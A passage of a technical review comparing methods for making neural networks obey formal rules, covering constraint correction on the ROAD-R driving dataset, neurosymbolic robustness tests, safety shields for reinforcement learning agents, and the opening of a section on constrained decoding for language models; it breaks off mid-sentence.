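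More accurate networks did not break fewer rules. The RCGRU network was more accurate than the C2D network but had more violations. Giunchiglia and colleagues found something similar when they trained four kinds of model on UK Biobank health records to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period can't be lower than the risk over a shorter one. The neural network's predictions broke this rule at least once for over 99% of patients, compared with about 20% for random forests, which were the least accurate models at the five-year mark.

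### A penalty, a correction, or both

Giunchiglia and colleagues tried three ways of using the rules:

- **A penalty in training.** This is a soft constraint based on fuzzy logic. For each rule, the program computes how far the rule falls short of being fully true, adds up the shortfalls and multiplies the total by a weight of 1, 10 or 100. They tested the product, Łukasiewicz and Gödel versions.
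- **A correction of the finished output.** This is a hard constraint applied after training, and it needs no access to the inside of the network.
- **Both together.**

The correction uses maximum satisfiability, a standard problem for which fast solvers exist. The 243 rules are hard constraints, which the output must satisfy. The network's 41 yes-or-no decisions are soft constraints, each with a penalty for overruling it. The solver finds the permitted output with the lowest total penalty. If every penalty is 1, this is the output with the fewest changes. That problem is NP-complete (see the previous section), but with 41 labels the solver took at most about a millisecond.

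Giunchiglia and colleagues also tested penalties that reflect how reliable each decision is. In the most refined version, the penalty for overruling a decision is the network's average precision on that label multiplied by its confidence in the decision. Suppose a network gives red a score of 0.8 and green a score of 0.6, and its average precision is 0.5 on red lights and 0.7 on green ones. The penalty is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for dropping red and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for dropping green, so the solver drops red even though it had the higher score.

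Average precision measures how well a network ranks its boxes for one label. A program sorts the boxes by score and calculates what share of them are correct at each point down the list, with missed objects lowering the result. A box counts as found if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The mean over all labels, on a scale from 0 to 100, was as follows:

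| Network | No rules | Penalty (Łukasiewicz) | Correction, fewest changes | Correction, weighted | Penalty and weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2D | 27.57 | 27.57 | 27.41 | 27.69 | 27.86 |
| I3D | 30.12 | 31.03 | 29.86 | 30.15 | 31.21 |
| RCGRU | 30.78 | 31.78 | 30.56 | 30.78 | 31.81 |
| RCLSTM | 30.49 | 31.63 | 30.09 | 30.51 | 31.65 |
| RCN | 29.64 | 31.02 | 29.39 | 29.82 | 31.02 |
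| SlowFast | 28.79 | 28.47 | 28.51 | 28.86 | 28.56 |

The penalty raised accuracy for four of the six networks, but no version of it significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule. One reason may be how fuzzy logic treats "or". In the Łukasiewicz version, the value of "a or b" is the sum of the two values, capped at 1. If a network gives each of the ten agents a score of 0.1, the scores add up to 1, so the rule "there must be an agent" counts as fully satisfied and the penalty is zero. But no agent passes a threshold of 0.5, so the prediction still breaks the rule.

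Both corrections produced full compliance. Correction by fewest changes made every network less accurate. The weighted correction never lowered accuracy and raised it by at most 0.18 points in the table.

The best combined model, built on RCGRU, broke no rules and scored 31.81, compared with 30.78 for RCGRU alone. Almost all of that gain came from the penalty, which reached 31.78 without the correction. The correction removed every violation from a network that had broken rules in at least 92% of its predictions, and added 0.03 points. On this measure, compliance and accuracy are nearly unrelated, partly because the correction moves an overruled score only just past the threshold, which often leaves the ranking of boxes nearly unchanged.

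Even the gain of about one point needs some caution, because Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best result from three penalty weights and nine correction thresholds, and did not report how much results varied over repeated training runs. Each of the three combined designs also made at least one network less accurate. Under a stricter test that required 75% overlap, the gain for RCGRU was slightly larger, from 15.98 to 17.27.

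### A pedestrian corrected into a traffic light

A correction can satisfy every rule in the list and still be badly wrong. Suppose a network draws a box around a pedestrian but no label passes the threshold of 0.5. The solver has to add an agent. Adding "pedestrian" takes three changes, because the rules also require an action and a location. Adding "traffic light" takes only one, because the rules don't require a traffic light to have a location or a colour. A solver that makes the fewest changes therefore labels every box with no label above the threshold as a traffic light.

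Weighting the changes does not always help. Suppose the network gives 0.45 to each of "pedestrian", "moving towards" and "left pavement", gives 0.01 to "traffic light", and has an average precision of 0.3 on every label. Adding the three correct labels has a penalty of 3 × 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.495. Adding "traffic light" has a penalty of 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297, so the solver still adds "traffic light", and the incorrect result satisfies all 243 rules.

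In this example, adding a rule about traffic lights would change whether the person is reported. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) gives "a traffic light always has a colour" as an example of a rule. If ROAD-R had such a rule for both its kinds of traffic light, the solver would have to add a colour as well. If that colour also scored 0.01, the wrong repair would have a penalty of 0.594 and the solver would choose the pedestrian. These scores are invented, and the published results don't show how often such repairs occurred, but the example illustrates why correcting by fewest changes lowered accuracy.

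### The same network with and without symbolic reasoning

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, measured more than accuracy. It compared pairs of systems that used the same type of neural network to process images or sound. The neural version used further learned layers to turn the network's output into an answer, while the symbolic version used a logic program. Because both versions used the same type of network, differences between them came mainly from how they derived answers from its output.

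The logic program calculated the answer from named concepts, for example by adding up digits, whereas the constraints in ROAD-R ruled out certain outputs. It was written in Scallop, a language that lets training signals pass through the program back to the network. To save computation, Scallop uses only the k most probable ways of reaching each answer. Two digits can add up to 3 in four ways (0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0), and with k = 3 the program uses only the three most probable.

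Richards and colleagues tested the pairs on these tasks, and on a line-tracing task that belongs with the later discussion of what learned concepts mean:

- Adding up two, three or five handwritten digits.
- Counting how many of two, three or five digits are a 3 or a 4.
- Sorting small photographs into the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset, using 11 concepts such as "has wheels" and "is mammal".
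- Identifying 11 kinds of leaf by shape, margin and texture.
- Recognising 13 spoken words from their phonemes, the basic sounds of speech.

They measured calibration by grouping answers according to the system's confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of correct answers in each group. The average gap and the largest gap are both zero for a perfectly calibrated system. They tested corruption with blurred, rotated or otherwise damaged inputs. To test attacks, they used a program with full access to the system, including its rules, to search for tiny changes to the input that would make the answer wrong. For digits and photographs, it could change each pixel by at most 3% of its range. For both corruption and attacks, the table gives the share of the original accuracy that each system lost. Lower numbers are better in every column except accuracy.

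| Task | Version | Accuracy | Average calibration gap | Largest calibration gap | Lost to corruption | Lost to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 2 digits | Neural | 0.984 | 0.012 | 0.377 | 0.378 | 0.080 |
| | Symbolic | 0.986 | 0.012 | 0.647 | 0.200 | 0.045 |
| Sum of 3 digits | Neural | 0.975 | 0.019 | 0.687 | 0.483 | 0.181 |
| | Symbolic | 0.978 | 0.019 | 0.626 | 0.353 | 0.066 |
| Sum of 5 digits | Neural | 0.283 | 0.345 | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.991 |
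| | Symbolic | 0.968 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.476 | 0.113 |
| 3s and 4s in 2 digits | Neural | 0.994 | 0.005 | 0.396 | 0.102 | 0.054 |
| | Symbolic | 0.993 | 0.006 | 0.576 | 0.067 | 0.032 |
| 3s and 4s in 3 digits | Neural | 0.988 | 0.011 | 0.286 | 0.155 | 0.100 |
| | Symbolic | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.719 | 0.101 | 0.050 |
| 3s and 4s in 5 digits | Neural | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.314 |
| | Symbolic | 0.985 | 0.014 | 0.684 | 0.134 | 0.071 |
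| CIFAR-10 | Neural | 0.772 | 0.127 | 0.579 | 0.196 | 0.972 |
| | Symbolic | 0.715 | 0.161 | 0.664 | 0.186 | 0.973 |
| Leaves | Neural | 0.863 | 0.066 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.600 |
| | Symbolic | 0.850 | 0.073 | 0.498 | 0.275 | 0.786 |
| Spoken words | Neural | 0.862 | 0.047 | 0.191 | not reported | 0.664 |
| | Symbolic | 0.877 | 0.054 | 0.345 | not reported | 0.849 |

(Richards and colleagues trained several symbolic versions with different values of k. The table shows the most accurate one for each task and, in a tie, the one with the smaller k.)

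### Where the symbolic version was more robust

The task of counting 3s and 4s gives the clearest evidence in favour of the symbolic version. With five digits, the two versions were about equally accurate on normal images, but an attack reduced the neural version's accuracy by 31% and the symbolic version's by only 7%. Richards and colleagues attribute this difference to the neural version's learned layers, because an attack can exploit faults in those layers as well as in the digit reader, while the symbolic version's counting has no such faults. The gap also widened as the number of digits grew.

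The result for sums of five digits isn't a fair comparison of robustness, though it looks far more dramatic. The neural version was right on only 28% of normal images, so it had never learned the task. Its loss of 99% of that accuracy under attack is weak evidence of how a competent network would respond. It probably failed to learn because the training examples were so uneven. Sums of five random digits range from 0 to 45, and the most common sums each turn up 6% of the time, while a sum of 0 turns up once in 100,000. The neural version had to learn addition from these examples, whereas the constrained version was given the formula.

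Sums of three digits allow a better comparison because both versions were about 98% accurate before the attack. Under attack, the neural version lost 18% of its accuracy and the symbolic version lost 7%.

The symbolic version also needed less data on arithmetic. When Richards and colleagues trained on 5% of the examples for three-digit sums, the symbolic version reached an accuracy of 0.917 and the neural version reached 0.178. For counting 3s and 4s, the accuracies were much closer, at 0.950 and 0.930. On CIFAR-10, the neural version was more accurate with 5% of the data, at 0.411 to 0.301, and remained so with more data.

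### Where it was not

On CIFAR-10, the symbolic version was about 6 percentage points less accurate and no better under attack, since both versions lost nearly all their accuracy. Its concepts may explain part of the difference in accuracy, because some describe features that an object has but the image doesn't show. The rules distinguish cats from dogs by "has retractable claws", which a tiny photograph rarely shows, and Richards and colleagues note that an aeroplane in flight may have its wheels folded away.

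For leaves and spoken words, attacks did more damage to the symbolic version than to the neural one at every value of k. After an attack, the symbolic version correctly identified about 18% of leaves and 13% of spoken words, compared with about 35% and 29% for the neural version. This may be because the answer depends on several concepts, so an attacker only has to change the easiest one. Corruption did not show the same pattern. On corrupted images of leaves, the symbolic version was right 61.6% of the time and the neural version 60.2%.

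The symbolic version was not better calibrated overall. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was similar on the digit tasks that both versions had learned, and larger on CIFAR-10, leaves and spoken words. Its maximum gap was usually larger, which Richards and colleagues attribute partly to its probabilities for the possible answers not having to add up to 1.

On the speech data, the neural version's accuracy differed by 6.5 percentage points between speakers from well-represented groups and other speakers. In the symbolic version, the difference was 11.2 points with k = 3, 7.5 with k = 10, 6.6 with k = 15 and 2.6 with k = 20. Only the last of these is clearly smaller than the neural version's. With 5%, 10% and 25% of the training data, however, the symbolic version had the smaller difference each time, by 1 to 2 points. This is encouraging for fairness between users, but it comes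 from one dataset of 13 words.

The tables support the claim that replacing learned reasoning with a rule removes a source of error when the rule is an exact operation, such as addition, and the network can read the inputs well. But the replacement can add a source of error when the rule depends on concepts that are hard to read from the input, so the tables don't support the broader claim that rules make networks robust.

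### Successors to ROAD-R

*CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024), later work from the same group as ROAD-R, builds the rules into the network's output layer and adapts the training loss to match, so that the network learns with the correction in place. The group reported better results than ordinary networks and earlier methods on 19 datasets. PiShield is a software package of such layers, which developers can use during training or add to a trained network. When the layer was used during training, mean average precision on ROAD-R rose from 0.288 to 0.303 (1.5 points on the scale used above), and the score for predicting gene functions rose from 0.225 to 0.241.

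*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to networks that generate artificial tables, such as invented patient records for research. The rules are linear inequalities, for example that a patient's highest haemoglobin reading can't be lower than the lowest. The layer goes through the columns in a fixed order and, if necessary, moves each value into the range that the rules and the earlier columns allow. If the first value must be at least as large as the second and the second must be above 5, the layer changes (7, 3) to (7, 5.1), using a margin of 0.1.

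Without the layer, the five generators they tested often broke the rules. On one dataset, four of them did so in more than 95% of their rows. With the layer, none ever did. To see whether the artificial data was also more useful, Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers on it and tested them on real data:

| Generator | No layer | Layer added after training | Layer used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
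| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 |

The numbers are F1 scores, which combine the share of detected cases that are real with the share of real cases that are detected. All the layers guarantee compliance, but adding one after training slightly lowered the score for four of the five generators, while training with it raised the score for four. In ROAD-R, too, the correction ensured compliance and training with the rules improved performance. Compliance did not make the data realistic. A classifier trained to tell artificial rows from real ones still reached F1 scores between about 0.87 and 0.92 when the generators had trained with the layer.

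In *Beyond the Convexity Assumption*, Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025) extended the method to rules with alternatives, such as "either this value is below 2 or that one is above 5". They again eliminated all violations and reported F1 score improvements of up to 21.4%.

### An independent test

The evidence so far for these layers came from the people who designed them. In November 2026, a different group, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, published a test in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*. They called the constraints in ROAD-R "very simple" and built a generator of artificial tasks whose rules can be made harder in controlled steps. They then compared an ordinary network with three alternatives: an exact solver that replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one, a sequential model, and CCN+. The sequential model has no access to the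 rules and predicts the outputs one at a time, taking earlier ones into account.

| Rules per output | Violations, ordinary network | Accuracy change, CCN+ | Accuracy change, exact solver | Accuracy change, sequential model | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | +1.0% | +3.9% | +7.5% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 0.0% | +2.9% | +6.2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | −1.6% | +1.6% | +3.1% | 0.0% |

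CCN+ had little effect on accuracy, and with 16,000 training examples it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network. The layer from *Beyond the Convexity Assumption* increased the error on numerical outputs, and its preparation step timed out with more than two rules per output.

The exact solver improved results, while in ROAD-R correcting outputs with the fewest changes lowered accuracy for every network, because the two studies scored outputs differently. Buleshnyi and colleagues counted an output as correct only if every part of it was right. All the true outputs in their data obey the rules, so an output that breaks a rule is already wrong, and changing it can't lower the score. ROAD-R scored each label separately, so a correction could lower the score by changing a label that was right. Engineers therefore need to decide whether partly correct outputs have any value before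 they can judge whether a correction helps.

The more important finding is that the sequential model came close to full compliance by learning from data alone, and was more accurate than any of the constrained systems. The six networks in ROAD-R scored each label separately, which makes contradictions easy to produce, so some of the advantage researchers credited to rules may come from comparing them with weak baselines. Buleshnyi and colleagues tested the sequential model only on artificial tasks with fixed training settings, so nobody yet knows whether it would do as well on street videos. It also does not guarantee compliance, and they suggest adding the exact solver to it.

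### From compliance to harm

In all these tests, correction layers and solvers removed every violation of the written rules, as the theorems predict. It is much less certain that this compliance improves safety. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues call PiShield's guarantee of compliance "ideal for safety-critical scenarios", but none of these experiments measured a safety outcome. No network controlled a vehicle, and average precision counts a missed pedestrian no more heavily than a mislabelled parked van.

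The rules in ROAD-R also fail to catch some of the most dangerous mistakes. They apply to the labels of a box, so they have no effect if the network fails to draw a box around a person. They check each frame separately, so a light that is "red" in one frame and "green" in the next breaks no rule. *Machine Learning with Requirements* opens its case for rules with a crash in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The ROAD-R rules forbid the combination "cyclist" and "pushing an object", but they allow "cyclist crossing from the left", which would have been just as wrong.

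Giunchiglia and colleagues expect a car's control software to check for contradictions, such as a traffic light that is both red and green. If it does, a constrained network, which never reports such contradictions, may not prevent any more accidents than an unconstrained one. It could still help if the correction, which has access to all 41 scores, selects the right colour more often than the control software would. To test this, researchers would need to run the same car, in simulation or on a closed track, with the rules in the network and with the rules only in the control software, and count collisions and unnecessary stops.

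## Experiments with learning agents whose actions are checked by a shield

Researchers test shields on agents that act, mostly in simulated grids, games and robots, whereas the perception networks in the last set of experiments controlled nothing. In many of these tests, the rule bans the harm directly, such as hitting an obstacle, so following the rule is nearly the same as being safe inside the simulation. An experiment can therefore measure how a shield affects both harm and useful work.

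The agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step an agent picks an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the task goes better. Over many attempts, or episodes, a program adjusts the agent's policy to raise the total reward per episode, called the return. Nobody tells the agent which actions are good, so it has to explore by trying actions with unknown results. Outside a simulator this is dangerous, because a car that learns this way might run red lights before it learns to stop at them.

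The usual way to discourage violations is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each one. This is a soft constraint, and the agent has to commit violations before it can learn from the penalty. A shield checks each action before the agent takes it, so it can prevent violations from the first episode onward.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Engineers had already designed shields for ordinary control software. In all their tests, the shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones, and they learned better in most. Forbidding actions can't improve the best policy available, but it can keep an agent from wasting its training on bad actions. They wrote that the main drawback was the need for someone to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when.

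### When the shield has the right model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, tested a shield that relies on a second policy, trained only to avoid violations. Before each action, the shield estimates the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy then takes over. If the probability is too high, the backup policy chooses the action instead. They ran one version with the exact transition probabilities and two versions that had to learn the risk. These are the results for MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game, where the rule had to hold in at least 99% of episodes:

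| Agent | Episodes without a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 39.6% | 0.989 |
| Penalty for violations | 88.3% | 0.925 |
| Shield with the exact model | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Shield with a learned model | 98.4% | 0.063 |
| Shield that learns the risk directly, without a model | 89.4% | 0.912 |

With the exact model, the shield removed almost all violations, which the theorems already guaranteed, at least up to the chosen limit. The more informative result is that the agent lost no reward.

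Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their exact shield with ProbShield, an earlier design that uses risk budgets of the kind described in the section on proofs. In theory ProbShield rules out no good policy, but that doesn't guarantee that an agent will find one. Its agents earned less reward on all four tasks, for example 19.0 against 26.3 on a grid with bombs. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the extra choices that the budgets create, which make learning harder.

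In two other grid worlds, a shield clearly helped the agent to learn. In the first, from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), an agent had to cross slippery tiles next to lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. Shields that blocked every action with a risk above 1% or 0.1% allowed only a few falls, and their agents earned high rewards early. The limit applies to each action, not to the whole episode. In the second grid, an adversary patrolled the route, and the shield was built on the assumption that the adversary would always make the worst possible move. The unshielded agent never learned to escape the adversary, while the shielded agent soon reached the goal reliably. Each result is an average of five training runs.

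### When the probabilities have to be learned

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields whose probabilities are estimated from samples. They compared shields built from observed frequencies with their robust shield, which assumes the worst values in an interval. They used two versions each of a streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action.

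With small and moderate samples, the shield built from frequencies often broke the safety limit because the samples could miss rare failures, although its agents often earned high rewards. If an action fails 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that ten trials contain no failure, in which case the shield treats the action as perfectly safe. The robust shields stayed within the limit wherever there was enough data to build one. With few samples they were so restrictive that the agents earned much less than they could have, but with more samples the results approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

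The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle outside a simulator. The grid with bombs has 225 cells and five actions, so collecting 20,000 samples of each action in each cell would take 22.5 million moves. A physical robot making one move per second would need about 260 days, and it would have to try the moves next to the bombs, which the shield is supposed to prevent. In Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem for learned models, the number of visits that guarantees safety grows with the square of the number of steps the shield looks ahead.

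They summarise their own experiments with learned risk by saying that both versions of the shield met the required level "in almost all cases", but in their result tables each version's average fell short on four of nine tasks, mostly by small amounts. The shield with a learned model never fell below 96.7%, whereas the agent with only a penalty fell as low as 87.7%. A soft constraint can still be enough on easy tasks, since the penalty alone met the required level on four tasks, nearly as many as either shield, and on two of those it also earned more reward than both.

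The most worrying result came from the learned model on MiniPacman, where the agent narrowly missed the required 99% and earned 6% of the unshielded agent's return. Goodall and Belardinelli say that problems arose mainly in larger state spaces, where estimating risks and exploring are harder. One possible explanation is that the shield blocks actions it has little data on, which prevents it from ever getting that data.

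### What safety costs in reward

On MiniPacman, the agent lost no reward under the exact shield, because it could earn its reward without taking risks. In the streaming task, the rule caps the use of the faster of two download rates, and the agent loses points when its buffer runs empty. Without a shield, Goodall and Belardinelli's agent lost almost no points but broke the cap in every episode. With the exact shield, it kept to the cap in 95% of episodes and lost 21 points on average. The rule is a quota, so the agent lost these points by complying with it rather than by preventing harm.

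Their tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, are closer to a real safety problem. A robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, using only camera images. Before each action, the shield uses a learned model of the world to simulate 512 possible futures, each 30 steps long. If more than about 1% of them contain a violation, the shield switches to the backup policy.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, penalty | Return, shield | Violation rate, no shield | Violation rate, penalty | Violation rate, shield |
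|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2 | 19.1 | 17.3 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6 | 12.7 | 7.9 | 0.188 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.004 |

The shield cut violations by about 90% or more on every task, but it also reduced the return by 22% on PointGoal1, 57% on CarGoal1 and 62% on PointGoal2. The penalty reduced the return less but prevented fewer violations, so the choice between the two methods depends on how bad a violation is. The shield also gives no formal guarantee on these tasks. It allows a 1% risk at each step, which sets no meaningful limit on the risk over a 1,000-step episode.

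Training with the shield took about twice as long as training without it. In the game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, a single run could take eight hours to a day.

The Seaquest results also show that a shield can improve safety with little loss of return when the rule fits the task. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield reduced violations by 86%, and the average return was 2,700, compared with 2,440 for the unshielded agent. With five runs each, this difference is well within the noise, but there is no sign that the shield lowered the return.

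### Safe but stuck

In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) built a shield for a simulated robot that can see obstacles only within a square around it. The shield treats everything outside the square as an obstacle, because something dangerous might be there. As the robot moves, the shield recomputes the safe actions, and it keeps using the old ones until the new ones cover the robot's position.

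The robot never hit anything, which the proof guarantees when obstacles stand still. But Corsi and colleagues report that it sometimes got stuck, which they call a known issue in shielding. They don't say how often this happened in their 70 test problems, so we can't tell how useful the shielded robot was.

Speed was also a problem. Preparing the shield took 3 to 19 minutes on a personal computer, which is acceptable because it happens only once. But each update then took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, while the simulated robot chose a new action every tenth of a second. A moving robot can't wait for the shield to update the way a simulator can.

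One remedy is to write progress into the rules. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, required a simulated agent to visit a moving charging station at least once in every 90 steps. Their method constantly computes how much time the agent has to spare:

spare time = time left − (distance to charger + charger's top speed × time left) / (agent's top speed − strongest drift)

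Suppose the charger is 15 metres away and can move 0.25 metres per step, and the agent can cover 1 metre per step after allowing for drift. With 60 steps left, the charger could end up at most 30 metres away, so the agent has 30 steps to spare and can continue its main task. With 20 steps left, the charger could end up 20 metres away, so the agent has no steps to spare. As the spare steps run out, the method adds a correction to the agent's chosen movement to steer it towards the charger.

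The agent met this rule in 99.56% of cases during training. With a harder set of rules, which added two more moving targets and short time windows, the rate fell to 95.2%. Both agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the area where they earned it. Yüksel and colleagues explain that most failures were slightly late arrivals and prove a bound on the delay. Whether a delay of that length is acceptable depends on the battery. The simulated agent could also move in any direction immediately, and the paper leaves the case of vehicles that need time to turn to later work.

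### Removing, replacing or adjusting an action

Shields also differ in how they intervene. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose, then swaps an unsafe action for a safe one. Projection changes an unsafe action to the nearest safe one, for example by reducing a speed of 60 km/h to the permitted 50 km/h.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) compared replacement, projection and masking, and found that replacement did best on their benchmarks. They suggest that projection might become more robust if it moved the action further inside the safe set instead of leaving it on the border. Masking is less well tested because researchers have used it mainly in grid worlds and games, where an agent has few actions to choose from.

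The choice between masking and replacement also depends on the software. Pranger and Könighofer point out that masking works only with learning algorithms that accept a list of permitted actions. Replacement works with any algorithm, but it can distort what the agent learns. If an agent proposes to run a red light, the shield brakes, and the training program credits the good result to the agent's proposal, the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by giving every blocked action a value of zero, which makes it unattractive as long as safe actions earn positive rewards.

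### When the model is wrong

Most of these tests don't show what a shield does when its model of the environment is wrong. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in an environment that matched the shield's assumptions, then deliberately changed it so that the assumptions no longer held.

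The first example is a pump in a mine that must run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. After training, the researchers let them occur together, so no action satisfies both rules. In the second example, Seaquest, the shield assumes that oxygen falls at a constant rate. After training, oxygen falls twice as fast once it drops to a certain level.

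They compared ordinary fixed shields with one that repairs its own rules. A monitor watches for violated assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, and a logic program looks for a weaker assumption that fits what happened. If no shield can satisfy the rules under the new assumption, the program weakens the rules as well, and then it computes a new shield. The table shows how often each agent met the rules:

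| Agent | Pump, training | Pump, changed environment | Seaquest, training | Seaquest, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0% | 0% | 19% | 0% |
| Penalty for violations | 100% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed shield | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Shield that repairs its rules | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fixed shields worked perfectly until a single change made them useless. This failure is a measured example of the scope objection, and nothing in the training results indicated that it would happen.

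In Seaquest, the agent with only a penalty coped with the change that made the fixed shield fail. It had learned to be extremely cautious, which left it with spare oxygen, but its return in training was about 20, compared with 224 for the agent with the fixed shield. A shield that intervenes only when its model requires it leaves no such margin, so an error in the model can lead directly to a violation. In the changed environment, the agent with the repairing shield earned a return of 59, more than twice that of the penalty agent.

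Georgescu and colleagues measured the repairing shield's perfect score against the repaired rules, one of which the repair had weakened. If there is methane, the pump no longer has to run when the water is high. A mine's engineers would probably want that, but allowing the pump to run despite the methane would also have removed the contradiction, and logic alone can't determine which danger is worse. An engineer can at least read the repaired rules and check them. The method also requires pausing the agent, which is easy with a game but may be impossible with a car, and it detects only the failure of assumptions that somebody wrote down.

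The pump example also shows that guaranteeing progress can require assumptions about the environment. Georgescu and colleagues wanted the shield to ensure that high water could always be cleared eventually. No shield can do that if methane never leaves the mine, so they had to assume that methane-free periods keep coming back. Even then, the shield only keeps the goal achievable and does not make the agent pursue it.

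### How much modelling a shield needs

Pranger and Könighofer, who build shielding tools, write that shielding has had little use in reinforcement learning because it requires "expertise in formal methods and substantial engineering effort". Krasowski and colleagues also list the need for expert knowledge of verification among its drawbacks. Alshiekh and colleagues judged the effort worthwhile where safety matters. None of them estimates the effort in hours or money.

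Designing a shield includes deciding which parts of the environment it can ignore. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' version of Pacman, the coins can be arranged in 2²⁸ ways (about 268 million) for each position of Pacman and the ghost. Coins don't affect whether the ghost catches Pacman, so the shield ignores them and needs only 4,624 states. Somebody has to recognize that leaving them out is safe. If the ghost moved faster after Pacman had eaten a certain number of coins, a model without the coins would be wrong.

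With Pranger and Könighofer's software, a user who already has a model can compute a shield and attach it to a standard training program in a few lines of code. The user still has to write the model in a specialised language, along with a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The software writes the model automatically for one library of grid worlds, but Pranger and Könighofer call modelling in general "a formidable challenge". The software also has to list every state individually, which limits it to small environments.

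### From the simulator to the street

Simulations are good for comparing methods because researchers can give every agent the same environment, let agents fail thousands of times without hurting anyone, and change one assumption at a time. They therefore provide fairly strong evidence that a correct shield works and that a fixed shield can fail completely when its model is wrong.

How often a shielded machine would cause harm on a real street depends on how well the model fits that street. Some of the simulations remove this problem by design. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the model from the grid world itself, so the two match automatically. This saves work, but it means that the test can't reveal a modelling mistake. Yüksel and colleagues give their agent the current positions and speeds of its targets, and Corsi and colleagues' shield detects every obstacle within range. None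 of the studies from 2025 and 2026 deliberately gave a shield false readings, so they don't measure the danger in the earlier traffic light example, where a shield lets a car through because the network classified the light as green.

In Goodall and Belardinelli's Safety Gym tests, the shield had to detect danger from camera images. Even on the hardest task, the shielded robot broke its rule about a ninth as often as the unshielded one.

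## Experiments on steering the text of language models with formal rules

Formal rules can limit the text a language model produces, much as a shield limits the actions of a robot or game character. A rule can be as simple as "the answer must be a number". Experiments with such rules are the most direct test of controllability, because researchers can change the rule, run the same model again, and measure both whether the text follows the rule and how good it is.

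### How a program blocks forbidden tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In constrained decoding, before the program picks a token, a checker works out which tokens could still lead to a text that satisfies a formal rule. The program then sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

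For simple rules, the checker is an automaton, like the ones that track a shield's rule. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for the rule that the phrase "gets cold" must appear. The automaton starts in a state that means no part of the phrase has appeared yet. It moves to a second state when "gets" appears, and to a third if "cold" follows directly. The text satisfies the rule if the automaton finishes in the third state.

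Suppose a text of at most 20 tokens must include the phrase "gets cold", and each word is one token. If the phrase has not appeared after ten tokens, the mask blocks only the token that would end the text, because there is still room for the phrase. If it has not appeared after 18 tokens, the mask allows only "gets" and then only "cold".

Some rules need a grammar. JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, allows brackets to be nested to any depth. An automaton with a fixed number of states can't keep track of them all, so a parser does the checking. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the main difficulty is that the model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols, since one token may cover part of a symbol or several symbols.

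### Why masking can favour the wrong opening

Suppose a model can open its answer in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.9, but only 1% of its continuations, measured by probability, satisfy the rule. Opening B has probability 0.1, and all its continuations satisfy the rule. The mask blocks neither opening, because each can still lead to a permitted text, so the answer starts with A 90% of the time.

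*AdapTrack* (2025) defines the correct result: permitted texts should keep the relative probabilities they have without the rule. Without the rule, the model produces a permitted text that starts with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and one that starts with B with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The correct probability of A is therefore

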